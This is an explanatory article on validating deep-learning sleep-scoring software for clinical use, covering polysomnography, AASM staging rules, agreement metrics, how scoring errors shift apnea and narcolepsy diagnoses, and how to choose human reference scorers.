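# Validating deep-learning sleep scoring for clinical use: from benchmark accuracy to unseen patients

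## How sleep is recorded, scored and compared

Sleep scoring turns an overnight recording of a sleeper's body signals into a timeline of sleep stages and a count of events such as pauses in breathing. Doctors use them to diagnose sleep apnea, narcolepsy and other disorders, and to check whether a treatment works. For half a century, trained technologists have scored sleep by eye. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built deep-learning software that does the staging in seconds and, in published tests, often agrees with a human scorer about as well as a second human does. Validation means testing whether that agreement will hold for a particular clinic's patients.

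### The recording

Polysomnography (PSG) is the overnight recording of sleep. *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008) describes the sensors. Electrodes on the scalp record brain waves (the electroencephalogram, EEG) from at least the front, center and back of the head. Electrodes beside the eyes record eye movements (the electrooculogram, EOG), and others on the chin and shins record muscle activity (the electromyogram, EMG). A heat sensor and a pressure sensor at the nose measure airflow, belts around the chest and belly measure breathing effort, and a clip measures blood oxygen. The laboratory also records heart rhythm, body position and usually video. Sleep staging relies on the EEG, EOG and chin EMG, while the other channels are used mostly to score events.

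A PSG usually covers a single night, which is often not typical of the person's sleep. *Polysomnography in Transition* (Leger, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) describes the "first night effect": people take longer to fall asleep, wake more often and get less REM sleep on their first night wearing the sensors. Better scoring, by a human or a machine, cannot correct for this effect.

### From epochs to a hypnogram

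The technologist works through the recording in 30-second epochs and gives each one a stage. An eight-hour recording has 960 epochs. If an epoch contains two stages, the technologist assigns the one that fills more of it. The sequence of stages is the hypnogram, which provides the figures in the patient's report, such as total sleep time (TST), the time to fall asleep and the minutes in each stage.

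The rules come from a manual published by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), the US professional body for the field. In 2007 it replaced a manual from 1968 that had split deep sleep into stages 3 and 4, which AASM merged into N3. Some large research collections, among them the Sleep Heart Health Study, still carry scorings made under the old rules, and researchers convert them by merging the two stages. Tripathi gives the marks of each stage under the 2007 rules:

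| Stage | What the technologist looks for |
|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz waves at the back of the head) in more than half the epoch; blinks or reading eye movements |
| N1 | Alpha gives way to low, mixed-frequency waves, mostly 4–7 Hz; slow rolling eye movements |
| N2 | Sleep spindles (bursts of 11–16 Hz lasting at least half a second) or K complexes (a sharp negative wave, then a positive one) |
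| N3 | Large slow waves, 0.5–2 Hz and over 75 microvolts, in at least 20% of the epoch |
| REM | Rapid eye movements, very low chin muscle tone and low, mixed-frequency brain waves |

Many epochs cannot be scored on their own, although the table may suggest otherwise. Once a spindle has appeared, the technologist keeps scoring N2 through later epochs without spindles until something ends the run, such as an arousal or a change to another stage. REM likewise continues through epochs without eye movements, as long as chin muscle tone stays low and no spindle or K complex appears. An epoch that contains only low-amplitude, mixed-frequency waves might therefore be N1, N2 or REM, and the technologist uses the neighboring epochs to decide.

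The manual also has rules for scoring arousals, breathing events, movements and cardiac events (AASM, 2023). An arousal is an abrupt shift in EEG frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of stable sleep. An apnea is a drop in airflow of 90% or more for at least ten seconds. It is obstructive if the chest and belly keep straining and central if they do not. A hypopnea is a partial drop in airflow, and the criteria for scoring one have changed. The 2007 rules required either a 30% drop with a 4% fall in blood oxygen or a 50% drop with a 3% fall. According to AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023), the 4% criterion is now optional. The apnea-hypopnea index (AHI) is the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep, so a staging error that changes TST also changes the AHI.

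Penzel and Salanitro (2025) estimate in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* that an experienced technologist takes 1.5 to 2 hours to score a study by hand, or about six or seven seconds for each of 960 epochs. This workload makes automation appealing, and professional opinion has become more favorable to it. In 2008, Tripathi wanted every recording scored by hand and strongly discouraged automated scoring. By 2023, the AASM recommended that recording systems let staff view the raw signals and edit an automated scoring. Two years later, Penzel and Salanitro judged certified staging software to be on a par with visual scoring, but still wanted it used as a complement to expert judgment.

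### How a deep network stages sleep

Most staging networks process a recording in two steps, much as a technologist looks at an epoch and then at its surroundings. One part of the network condenses each 30-second epoch into a short list of numbers that describes its content. Another part adjusts each list using the lists from other epochs in the same run. A final step, the softmax, converts the result into five probabilities that add up to 1, one per stage. For example, an epoch might get 0.05 for wake, 0.30 for N1, 0.60 for N2, 0.01 for N3 and 0.04 for REM. The software then records N2, the most probable stage, in the hypnogram.

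*SleepTransformer* (Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) follows this plan closely, using a single EEG channel. It cuts each epoch into 29 time slices and describes each slice by the strength of 128 frequency bands. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each slice, combines the slices into one list of 128 numbers. A second stack of attention layers then weighs the epochs in the sequence against one another. DeepResNet divides the work the same way but uses convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors along the signal, to extract features within each epoch, and recurrent layers to pass information along the sequence in both directions. The design is still in use; *SleepStageNet* (Alhazmi, 2026) combines a convolutional epoch encoder with recurrent and attention layers for patients with acute stroke.

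U-Sleep (Perslev, Darkner and colleagues, 2021) takes one EEG and one EOG channel for the whole night at once. Twelve convolutional blocks compress the signal and twelve more expand it back to full time resolution. A final module then averages over each 30-second window to produce a probability for each of the five sleep stages. Because of the compression, each output depends on up to 13.5 minutes of signal. If the recording has several EEG and EOG channels, U-Sleep stages the night once for every possible EEG and EOG pair and adds up the probabilities. It does not use the chin EMG, although the scoring manual relies on chin tone to recognize REM. In preliminary experiments with an earlier version, adding the EMG did not improve the results.

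All three networks are trained to reproduce human sleep staging. For each epoch that a human has staged, the network receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's choice. If the technologist chose N2, the penalty is 0.36 when the network gave N2 a probability of 0.7 and 2.30 when it gave 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights (about 3.1 million in U-Sleep) to reduce the average penalty. The human labels include the scorers' habits and mistakes, so the networks are trained to reproduce those too.

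These research models are published designs, often with free code, that only assign sleep stages. Sleep clinics normally buy commercial autoscoring software, a finished product that often also scores arousals, breathing events and leg movements, and whose maker has to answer to regulators. It may contain a network much like the ones above, or an older method. *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) retrained U-Sleep, DeepResNet and SleepTransformer on a common collection of up to 27,494 recordings. It reported that no staging algorithm of the published machine-learning kind had yet entered daily clinical routine. A good result for a research model is therefore weak evidence about any commercial product, and vice versa.

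### Accuracy, kappa and F1

To mark the software, an evaluator lays its hypnogram beside a human one, the reference scoring, and counts. Accuracy is the simplest count:

accuracy = epochs with the same stage in both scorings ÷ all epochs

Its weakness is that sleep is lopsided. N2 fills about half of many nights, so two scorers who knew the usual proportions and guessed at random would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

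κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement (the accuracy) and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. p_e is the sum, over all five stages, of the share of epochs that one scoring gives to a stage times the share that the other gives to it.

Take an invented night of 1,000 epochs in which the software and the technologist each assign 140 epochs to wake, 50 to N1, 540 to N2, 120 to N3 and 150 to REM. The products add up to 0.35, mostly because of N2 (0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29). Suppose the two scorings match on 850 epochs. Accuracy is then 85%, and

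κ = (0.85 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65 = 0.77

Kappa is still a single number for the whole night, and it can hide a stage that the software handles badly. The F1 score looks at one stage at a time. It combines precision (of the epochs the software called N3, how many the reference also called N3) with recall (of the reference's N3 epochs, how many the software found):

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

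TP counts the epochs that both scorings give to the stage, FP those that only the software does, and FN those that only the reference does. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores. On the invented night the matches might fall like this:

| Stage | Epochs in each scoring | Epochs that match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 140 | 126 | 0.90 |
| N1 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| N2 | 540 | 485 | 0.90 |
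| N3 | 120 | 84 | 0.70 |
| REM | 150 | 135 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | macro-F1 0.76 |

Without N1, the average F1 of the other four stages would be 0.85. N1 makes up 5% of this night but has a fifth of the weight in the macro-F1. If the software correctly labeled ten of the N1 epochs it had mistaken for N2, accuracy would rise by one point and macro-F1 by three.

Dei Rossi and colleagues combined their retrained networks into an ensemble, SOMNUS, that averages the networks' probabilities, and tested it on seven datasets not used in training. Its average F1 was 88% for wake, 86% for N2, 90% for REM and 72% for N3, but only 46% for N1. N1 is short and falls between waking and sleep, and it is also the stage human scorers agree on least. A macro-F1 in the high 0.70s can therefore accompany quite good staging of everything except N1, but it can also accompany poor staging of N3, so it is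 worth asking for all five scores.

Macro-F1 helps detect software that favors the most common sleep stage. Software that scored every epoch of the invented night as N2 would reach 54% accuracy, but its kappa would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.14.

All of these measures depend on which epochs are included. Adding 1,000 correctly scored daytime wake epochs to the invented night raises accuracy from 85% to 92.5% and kappa from 0.77 to 0.87, even though the staging of sleep has not improved. Macro-F1 rises only from 0.76 to 0.78.

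Something similar probably happened with Sleep-EDF, a widely used public dataset whose recordings run through day and night. Phan and colleagues trimmed each recording to the time in bed plus 30 minutes on either side. In the version that Perslev and colleagues list, 153 recordings total 144 days, or almost 23 hours each. Dei Rossi and colleagues largely followed the data preparation of Perslev and colleagues, and compared SOMNUS with the published SleepTransformer figures. SOMNUS had higher accuracy (0.92 to 0.85) and kappa (0.84 to 0.79) but lower macro-F1 (0.75 to 0.79). SleepTransformer was trained on Sleep-EDF, which may explain its better macro-F1. The many hours of easy wake probably explain SOMNUS's higher accuracy and kappa, so comparing the accuracies alone would be misleading.

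### One score for the dataset, or one for each night

Papers score a whole test set in two ways. One is to pool every epoch from every person and compute a single kappa or F1. The other is to compute the score for each night and average over the nights. Pooling lets people with a lot of a given stage dominate that stage's score, while averaging weights each night equally, and so each person equally if everyone contributes one night.

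Suppose one patient has 100 epochs of N3, and the software finds 90 of them and wrongly labels 10 others as N3, for an F1 of 0.90. A second patient has four epochs of N3, and the software finds one and wrongly labels three others as N3, for an F1 of 0.25. The pooled F1 is 0.88 and the per-night average is 0.58. Both are correct, but the pooled F1 describes performance on the typical N3 epoch, and nearly all of those epochs come from the first patient, while the average describes performance on the typical patient.

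The difference between pooled and per-patient scores matters most for the people a sleep clinic sees, because severe apnea breaks up sleep and leaves little N3. Perslev and colleagues published both scores for U-Sleep on DOD-O, a set of 55 patients with obstructive sleep apnea. The pooled F1 for N3 was 0.74, but the average over patients was 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so N3 scoring was very poor for some patients. Macro-F1 was 0.79 pooled and 0.76 per patient. On a companion set of 25 healthy sleepers, it was 0.82 pooled and 0.79 per patient.

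A gap of 0.03 is as large as many of the improvements that papers report. On the same 55 patients, SOMNUS has a pooled macro-F1 of 0.82 against U-Sleep's 0.79, but comparing SOMNUS's per-night score of 0.79 with U-Sleep's pooled score would make the two look tied. Dei Rossi and colleagues rightly consider the per-night figure more clinically appropriate, since a doctor treats one patient at a time and a good average doesn't help a patient whose night is scored badly. Papers should report the spread over nights alongside the per-night average, because an average of 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.10 leaves many patients in the 0.60s.

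Even the per-night average describes only the nights in the test set. U-Sleep's 0.76 holds for 55 particular patients, the equipment that recorded them and the five experts who scored them. A clinic considering such software needs to know how wrong the hypnogram is likely to be for its next patient, and whether the error would change what the doctor does. That patient may be older or on medication, the clinic may use another make of amplifier, and its technologists may have their own scoring habits. Penzel and Salanitro discuss a study from a single sleep center in which two experienced technologists agreed closely with each other, but the automated software agreed with them unexpectedly poorly. The center could not have predicted from a benchmark score whether the software would perform above or below average there.

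## How a scoring error becomes a wrong diagnosis

Many scoring errors don't affect a patient's care. If the software scores ten scattered N2 epochs as N3, the report gains five minutes of deep sleep, which almost certainly won't change what the doctor does. Other errors of the same size move a patient across a threshold that decides a diagnosis or an insurance claim. A validator needs to identify these errors before testing, because they determine which patients to include and what to count.

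### Stating the intended use

Validation starts with a written statement of intended use that names the patients, the recordings, the decisions based on the output, and the human review that precedes those decisions. A hospital laboratory's statement might cover adults with suspected sleep apnea who have a full PSG during one attended night. The software stages sleep and scores arousals and breathing events, a technologist reviews the whole recording and corrects the scoring, and a physician uses the AHI to choose a treatment. The statement should also name exclusions, such as children and anyone being assessed for narcolepsy.

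The wording on human review needs care because a technologist who corrects every recording will catch errors that one who glances at the summary page will miss. The two arrangements therefore need different tests. A clinic can have the editing feature that AASM recommends and hardly use it.

In *Validation of a deep learning-based system for sleep staging, arousal detection*, Sousa, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) tested DeepRESP, a program from the Icelandic company Nox Medical, on 88 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. DeepRESP works with home-test signals and infers sleep from breathing belts, without EEG. The team, which included Nox employees, states that the company trained and validated it only on diagnostic recordings, and that nobody has assessed it in patients who use breathing support. They also warn that the results may not carry over to people with neuromuscular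 disease or severe insomnia. A clinic that used DeepRESP for any of these patients would have no evidence that it scores their sleep accurately, however good the published agreement.

### The cut-offs at 5, 15 and 30

Doctors grade sleep apnea by the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI). *Role of arousal in diagnosing sleep apnea in atrial fibrillation patients* (Sousa, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) gives the international diagnostic criteria. *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure (CPAP) Therapy For Obstructive Sleep Apnea (OSA)* (CMS, 2008) gives the payment rule, still in force, of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. CPAP, the standard treatment, uses a machine that holds the airway open by blowing air through a mask.

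| AHI | Severity class | Diagnosis of obstructive sleep apnea | Medicare pays for CPAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | None | No | No |
| 5 to under 15 | Mild | Only with symptoms or a related illness | Only with listed symptoms or illnesses, such as daytime sleepiness, hypertension or a past stroke |
| 15 to under 30 | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| 30 or more | Severe | Yes | Yes |

Medicare pays for 12 weeks at first and continues only if the patient benefits. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Oklahoma's *Medical Management of Sleep Related Breathing Disorders* (2026) sets the same two levels as Medicare for self-adjusting machines: 15 or more events per hour, or 5 or more with signs or symptoms. Spanish guidelines recommend airway pressure treatment at 15, or at 5 with symptoms or cardiovascular disease, according to *Impact of Sleep Apnea Treatment in Patients with Unexplained Syncope*. None of these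 rules uses 30, which only separates moderate from severe disease.

For a patient without symptoms, 15 is the most important cut-off, because an AHI above it is enough for a diagnosis. The cut-off has little biological basis. *Precision medicine approaches in obstructive sleep apnoea* describes the AHI cut-offs as "largely arbitrary" and poorly correlated with symptoms and treatment outcomes. A patient whose AHI rises from 14.7 to 15.04 is no sicker, but may now be diagnosed and given a CPAP machine.

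### Nine minutes of sleep

A small error in total sleep time can change a patient's severity category. The apnea-hypopnea index (AHI) is 60 times the number of events, divided by total sleep time in minutes. A patient with 98 events in 400 minutes of sleep has an AHI of 14.7, which is mild. If the software finds the same 98 events but scores nine minutes less sleep, the AHI becomes 98 × 60 ÷ 391 = 15.04, which is moderate. Nine minutes is 18 epochs, and the software may have matched the technologist on all the others.

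If the number of events stays the same, an AHI of A rises to 15 when the software underestimates TST by a fraction of 1 − A/15. For an AHI of 14.7, that is 2%, or eight minutes of this patient's sleep. For an AHI of 12, it is 20%, or 80 minutes. Errors in TST are therefore dangerous mainly for patients already close to a cut-off.

The number of events often changes too, though. Under the usual scoring practice, an event that begins in a wake epoch doesn't count, so scoring sleep as wake can also remove events. If just one of the 98 events began in the nine minutes wrongly scored as wake, the AHI is 97 × 60 ÷ 391 = 14.9 and the patient stays in the mild class. Losing sleep that has few events raises the AHI, while losing sleep that has many lowers it. A validator should therefore compute the AHI from the software's own stages and events together, rather than estimate the AHI error from the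 TST error.

The opposite mistake, scoring wake as sleep, lowers the AHI. A patient with 102 events in 400 minutes of sleep has an AHI of 15.3, and adding ten minutes of misscored wake lowers it to 14.9. Without one of the listed symptoms or illnesses, that patient no longer qualifies for CPAP under Medicare.

When a recording contains less than two hours of sleep, Medicare requires as many events as would have met the threshold in two full hours, or 30 events for an AHI of 15. Someone with 27 events in 100 minutes of sleep has an AHI of 16.2 but does not qualify, so in this range a falsely short TST raises the AHI without helping the patient qualify.

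TST also varies naturally from night to night, but this need not change the AHI much. Leger and colleagues cite a study in which apnea patients slept about 26 minutes longer on the second night while their average AHI stayed fairly stable, presumably because longer sleep includes more events. A staging error can change the measured sleep time without changing the number of events, which changes the AHI.

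The TST path is the easiest to explain but probably not the most common. *Automated Versus Manual PSG Scoring* (Azaklı Yazıcı, Çalık and colleagues, 2026) had two human scorers and the commercial program Somnolyzer each score 42 nights from an Istanbul hospital. The three median TSTs were within two minutes of one another, but the median AHIs were 7.35 and 9.85 for the humans and 11.6 for the software. Most of the disagreement in AHI must therefore have come from the scoring of respiratory events.

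### Missed arousals and missing hypopneas

Most of those events are hypopneas. Under the rule that the AASM now recommends, a hypopnea needs a drop in airflow of at least 30% for at least ten seconds, plus either a fall in blood oxygen of at least 3% or an arousal. When oxygen falls by less than 3%, the event counts only if there is an arousal. If the software misses that arousal, the hypopnea isn't counted and the AHI falls.

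Sousa and colleagues (2025) scored the same 88 patients with and without arousals as a criterion for hypopneas. With arousals, 68 patients had severe apnea. With the 3% oxygen criterion alone, 37 did, and the average number of hypopneas per night fell from 200 to 82. The hospital offered CPAP to everyone with an AHI of 15 or more, which meant 83 patients when arousals counted. Without arousals it would have meant 64, so 19 patients would have lost the offer of treatment. This comparison is close to the worst case, because it corresponds to software that misses every arousal. The patients also came from a single cardiology center and all had apnea.

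In a clinic that bills Medicare, the same software error may do no harm, because Medicare counts a hypopnea only if blood oxygen falls by 4%. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (2025), an analysis of 1,354 sleep studies from a Boston hospital, notes that many commercial insurers use the same rule. It also found that women's odds of qualifying under the 4% rule were about half those of men, after adjustment for age, weight and other illnesses. The statement of intended use should therefore specify the hypopnea rule, and a clinic that reports under both rules needs the software tested under both.

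Arousals are also hard for people to score. In the Istanbul study, one human scorer marked a median of 4.75 arousals per hour, the other marked 18.3, and Somnolyzer marked 14.6. The software therefore seems to overcount arousals compared with the first scorer and undercount them compared with the second.

A validator also cannot assume which way a product will err. Somnolyzer's AHIs were higher than both human scorers'. *Agreement between automated and manual scoring of level 3 home sleep apnea* (Khadadah, Alanazi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for home devices, whose automatic scoring detected fewer hypopneas than manual scoring and underestimated severity in up to 44.5% of moderate cases. Those devices record no EEG, so missed arousals cannot explain the gap.

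### REM in the wrong place, or nowhere

Errors in scoring REM sleep can affect diagnoses that don't depend on the AHI, such as narcolepsy, a disorder of severe daytime sleepiness. People with narcolepsy often enter REM within minutes of falling asleep, while most people take an hour or more. Doctors usually test for it with a night of PSG followed by a series of daytime naps. The criteria are an average of eight minutes or less to fall asleep during the naps, and REM within 15 minutes of sleep onset at least twice, one of which can be in the overnight recording. If the software scores a patient's first REM epochs as N1, which has a similar low-voltage EEG, it can miss one of the two required early REM onsets. It can also add a false one by scoring N1 as REM at the start of the night.

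Published agreement on REM latency, the time from sleep onset to the first REM epoch, gives little reassurance on this point. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two scorings give every patient the same value. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023) reported an ICC of 0.96 between two humans and about 0.86 between human and software. In the Istanbul study, Somnolyzer reached 0.94 against the average of two humans, who reached only 0.83 with each other. Averaging two scorers gives a steadier reference, which raises the software's ICC. More importantly, the shortest REM latency in that study was 58 minutes, so no patient was near the 15-minute line. A product meant for narcolepsy assessment needs testing on patients with narcolepsy, and on the nap recordings too if the software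 will score them.

Even with perfect scoring, diagnosis would still be limited by how repeatable the test itself is. Leger and colleagues describe a Danish study in which the PSG and nap test had a repeat reliability of 0.80 in narcolepsy with low hypocretin, the brain chemical whose loss causes the main form of the disease, but only 0.3 in other disorders of excessive sleepiness.

Missed REM can hide REM sleep behavior disorder, in which the normal muscle paralysis of REM fails and people act out their dreams, sometimes injuring themselves or a bed partner. The disorder is often an early sign of Parkinson's disease. To confirm it, the doctor needs to find persistent muscle activity in the epochs scored as REM. But the disorder removes the low chin muscle tone that helps a scorer recognize REM. Software that relies on the chin signal may score these epochs as wake or N1, and the report then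 shows little REM, with nothing abnormal in it.

Overall agreement can be high even when a model misses many REM epochs, because most of the night is not REM. DeepRESP agreed with the human scoring on whether an epoch was REM in 95% of epochs but found only 77% of the REM epochs.

### Turning the paths into a hazard table

Manufacturers have to trace how a scoring error could lead to harm under formal risk-management standards, and a clinic can do a shorter version in a one-page table. Each row lists an error, the harm it could cause, the person who might catch the error, and the measurement that would reveal it.

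| Error | Clinical effect | Who could notice | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep scored as wake | AHI usually too high; a mild case becomes moderate | Technologist who checks the EEG; nobody who sees only the report | TST error per patient; share of patients who change class |
| Wake scored as sleep | AHI too low; diagnosis or coverage refused | Patient who remembers lying awake; technologist on video | The same, with enough poor sleepers in the test |
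| Missed arousal | Hypopneas without an oxygen drop vanish; AHI too low | Technologist who compares airflow with EEG | Arousals per hour; AHI with and without arousal-based hypopneas |
| Missed or false hypopnea | AHI wrong in either direction | Technologist who reviews the airflow | Hypopneas per hour; direction of class changes |
| First REM period missed or scored late | Evidence for narcolepsy lost | Physician who finds the report at odds with the symptoms | Share of early REM periods found, in narcolepsy patients |
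| False REM at sleep onset | Evidence for narcolepsy invented | Technologist who checks the first 15 minutes | False early REM periods in sleepy patients without narcolepsy |
| REM with muscle activity scored as wake or N1 | REM sleep behavior disorder missed | Bed partner; technologist who watches the video | Share of REM epochs found, in patients with the disorder |

The third column shows where human review is needed. A physician may well ask for a second look at a night with no REM sleep. But an AHI of 15.04 in place of 14.7 looks ordinary, and no one who reads only the report would question it. Protection against that error has to come from the test or from a technologist who is required to review borderline nights.

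### How often human scorers change the diagnosis

If a test finds that the software puts a quarter of patients in a different severity class from the technologist, how alarming that is depends on how often a second technologist would do the same.

For *Temporal and sleep stage-dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, a study from the European research program Sleep Revolution, Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024) had ten experts from seven sleep centers score the same 50 home recordings from healthy volunteers and people at risk of sleep disorders. Only 34% of participants received the same apnea severity class from all ten experts. Depending on the scorer, between 26% and 52% of participants were classed as having no apnea. The experts mostly disagreed about whether an event had happened. When the researchers grouped events scored at about the same time, at least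 five of the ten experts had marked an event of any type in only 40% of the groups.

The patient mix explains part of this. The median AHI was 7.2, and 22% of AHIs lay within one event per hour of a cut-off, where a few hypopneas can change the severity class. The experts also corrected an automatic scoring, as many clinics do, rather than scoring from scratch. This probably made their scores more alike, so they might agree even less when starting from an unscored recording.

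The 34% figure is the wrong baseline for judging the software because it requires ten people to agree, and it would shrink further with twenty. A test that compares one program with one human needs the rate at which two humans agree. In this study, two experts put the same patient in the same class 76% of the time on average, and between 54% and 88% depending on the pair. Software that disagrees with a technologist on 24% of similar patients therefore does about as well as a second expert would. Without that baseline, the validator might reject a product for errors that any second scorer would make, or accept one with a 10% error rate on patients so severe that humans would never disagree about them.

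The human baseline has to come from the same nights, because it depends heavily on how many patients are near a cut-off. At least two people therefore score the validation recordings independently, and the validator compares the software with the scorers and the scorers with each other on the same patients. Choo and colleagues argued for this design.

Software can change patients' severity class as often as a second technologist would and still bias diagnoses. Suppose 24 of 100 patients change class. Between two technologists, 12 might move up and 12 down. If the software moves 22 up and two down, the rate is the same, but the clinic will consistently overdiagnose apnea for as long as it uses the product. The validator should therefore report the direction of the changes and count jumps of two classes. Penzel and Salanitro would also ask whether scoring differences alter real treatment decisions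 and patient outcomes. That is a better question, because doctors weigh symptoms as well as the AHI, but answering it requires a much larger study.

### Bland-Altman limits for TST and AHI

Class changes are easy to understand but crude, since a patient can move from 16 to 29 without changing class. The standard way to look at the errors themselves is Bland-Altman analysis. For each patient, the validator subtracts the human value from the software value and plots the difference against the average of the two. The mean of the differences is the bias. If their standard deviation is SD, the limits of agreement are

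bias ± 1.96 × SD

and about 95% of patients should fall between them, provided the differences follow a roughly normal distribution.

Suppose the software underestimates TST by 5 minutes on average, with an SD of 15 minutes. The 95% limits of agreement are then −34 and +24 minutes. The patient with 98 events needed a loss of eight minutes to reach the moderate class, so if the event count stays the same, the software would misclassify about 42% of patients like this one. For the patient with 12 events per hour, who needed a loss of 80 minutes, the risk is practically zero.

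Correlation coefficients don't show whether scoring errors change diagnoses. Software that added six events per hour to every patient's AHI would correlate perfectly with the technologist's scores. The ICC does penalize a constant shift, but it can still be high when patients differ widely. The ten Sleep Revolution experts had an ICC of 0.93 for the AHI on the same recordings where two thirds of participants changed severity class.

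DeepRESP had almost the same ICC, 0.92. The mean difference between its AHIs and the human-scored ones was 6.4 events per hour, with limits of agreement of −6.8 and +19.6. For TST, the mean difference was 18.5 minutes, with limits of −66 and +103. A shift of 6.4 can turn an AHI of 12 into about 18, or 18 into about 12, so a report needs to state which scoring was subtracted from the other.

The limits of agreement between expert scorers are also wide. *Autonomic arousal detection and cardio-respiratory sleep staging improve the accuracy* cites earlier work in which experts' AHIs agreed within about ±18 to 22 events per hour, with a bias under 1.5. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but DeepRESP's scatter (about ±13 around its mean) seems no worse than the scatter between experts, while its bias is about four times larger. A maker can often correct a bias by adjusting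 the software. Scatter is harder to remove, so a clinic has to accept it or have a technologist review nights with an AHI near a cut-off.

A single pair of limits of agreement can also mislead, because AHI differences usually grow with the AHI. A technologist and a program may differ by 20 events per hour in a patient with an AHI of 80 and by two in a patient with an AHI of 8. Limits calculated from all patients together then overstate the error for patients with mild apnea and understate it for those with severe apnea. The simplest remedy is to calculate separate limits for patients with an AHI between about 5 and 30, where the cut-offs are.

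The limits are estimates. With 88 patients, DeepRESP's upper AHI limit of 19.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 15.9 to 23.4. Testing 20 nights would give an interval about twice as wide, so a clinic should decide how large an error it can tolerate, and how precisely it needs to estimate the limits, before choosing how many nights to score.

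## Choosing the human scoring to test against

The errors in the previous section were all differences between the software's figures and a technologist's. Sleep staging has no independent check comparable to a biopsy, because the scoring manual defines the stages by how the signals look to a trained scorer. A staging test therefore measures agreement with people, and its result depends on which scorers the validator chooses and how the validator handles their disagreements.

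### How far human scorers disagree on stages

Human scorers disagree on roughly one epoch in five. The largest body of evidence comes from an AASM quality program in which scorers stage the same fragments of recordings. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013) analyzed more than 3.2 million decisions by over 2,500 scorers on 1,800 epochs. On average, a scorer chose the majority's stage 82.6% of the time. Agreement was highest for REM and lowest for N3 (67.4%) and N1 (63.0%). Scorers had particular trouble with the last epoch of wake before sleep, the first epoch of N2 after N1 and the first epoch of REM after N2.

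Scoring problems at sleep onset matter out of proportion to the number of epochs they affect, because they can change the measured time to fall asleep, on which the nap test for narcolepsy depends. Leger and colleagues point out that any unreliability in scoring N1 carries over to this measurement.

In *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 studies of manual scoring and found an overall kappa of 0.76. By stage, kappa was 0.70 for wake, 0.69 for REM, 0.57 for both N2 and N3, and only 0.24 for N1. The overall and stage figures can't describe the same scorings, because overall kappa is a weighted average of the stage kappas and can't exceed all of them. According to Leger and colleagues, seven of the studies supplied the overall figure and the other four supplied the stage figures. The 0.24 for N1 and the overall 0.76 are therefore not a matched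 pair for a validator who wants a human baseline for N1.

Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, compared how the project's ten scorers staged the same 50 nights. Overall kappa was 0.71, with 0.86 for REM and 0.41 for N1. All ten scorers agreed on 48% of epochs. They unanimously scored 141 epochs as N1, about 4% of those the majority scored as N1. Agreement was lower in people with more apnea, so a baseline from healthy sleepers overstates how well scorers agree on sleep clinic patients.

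Dividing the scorers' totals by the 50 nights shows what the disagreement does to a patient's report:

| Minutes per night | Lowest scorer | Average of the ten | Majority vote | Highest scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 39 | 59 | 60 | 76 |
| N1 | 20 | 38 | 33 | 60 |
| N2 | 164 | 203 | 211 | 232 |
| N3 | 53 | 95 | 89 | 127 |
| REM | 78 | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Total sleep time | 410 | 426 | 426 | 447 |

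The scorers who found the most and the least N3 also had the lowest kappa of any pair, 0.58. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that some scorers measure the slow waves in an epoch while others judge its overall appearance. The highest and lowest scorers differ by 37 minutes on TST, although it looks steadier than N3. In the earlier example, a difference of nine minutes was enough to change the classification from mild to moderate apnea.

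Scorers can agree much better than this. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports a kappa of 0.93 among three experts on 30 people. In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026) trained four scorers from different institutions to match a lead scorer, with up to about four rounds of rescoring. Afterwards, each scorer reached a kappa of 0.86 to 0.88 against the consensus of the others. However, the scorers had trained on 25 of the 27 nights in that comparison, and all 27 came from healthy people, so agreement on new patients is probably lower.

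Scorers may also agree closely only because they share a habit. In the Sleep Revolution data, both scorers in each of the three pairs that agreed most came from the same center. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, found the same pattern in 95 nights scored by panels of 6, 9 or 12 people. In the panel of 12, one member of the pair that agreed most had the second-lowest agreement with the panel as a whole.

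### What each kind of reference costs and how it biases the result

*Dreem Open Datasets* (Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues, 2019) puts the time to stage one night at 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, each scorer would need 20 to 40 hours for a validation set of 40 nights, and longer if they also mark arousals and breathing events.

Most published tests use one scorer, which is the cheapest reference but rewards software for reproducing one person's habits. Even with a panel, the result can depend heavily on who does the scoring. Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked for Philips, the maker of Somnolyzer, tested the program against a panel of six scorers and a panel of 12. Against the panel of six, Somnolyzer found 92% of the N3 epochs, but only 60% of the epochs it labeled N3 were N3 in the reference. Against the panel of 12, it found 66% of the N3 epochs, and 92% of its N3 labels matched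 the reference. The same program would seem to overscore deep sleep in the first test and underscore it in the second. The nights also differed, but Bakker and colleagues attribute most of the difference in results to how the panels scored N3.

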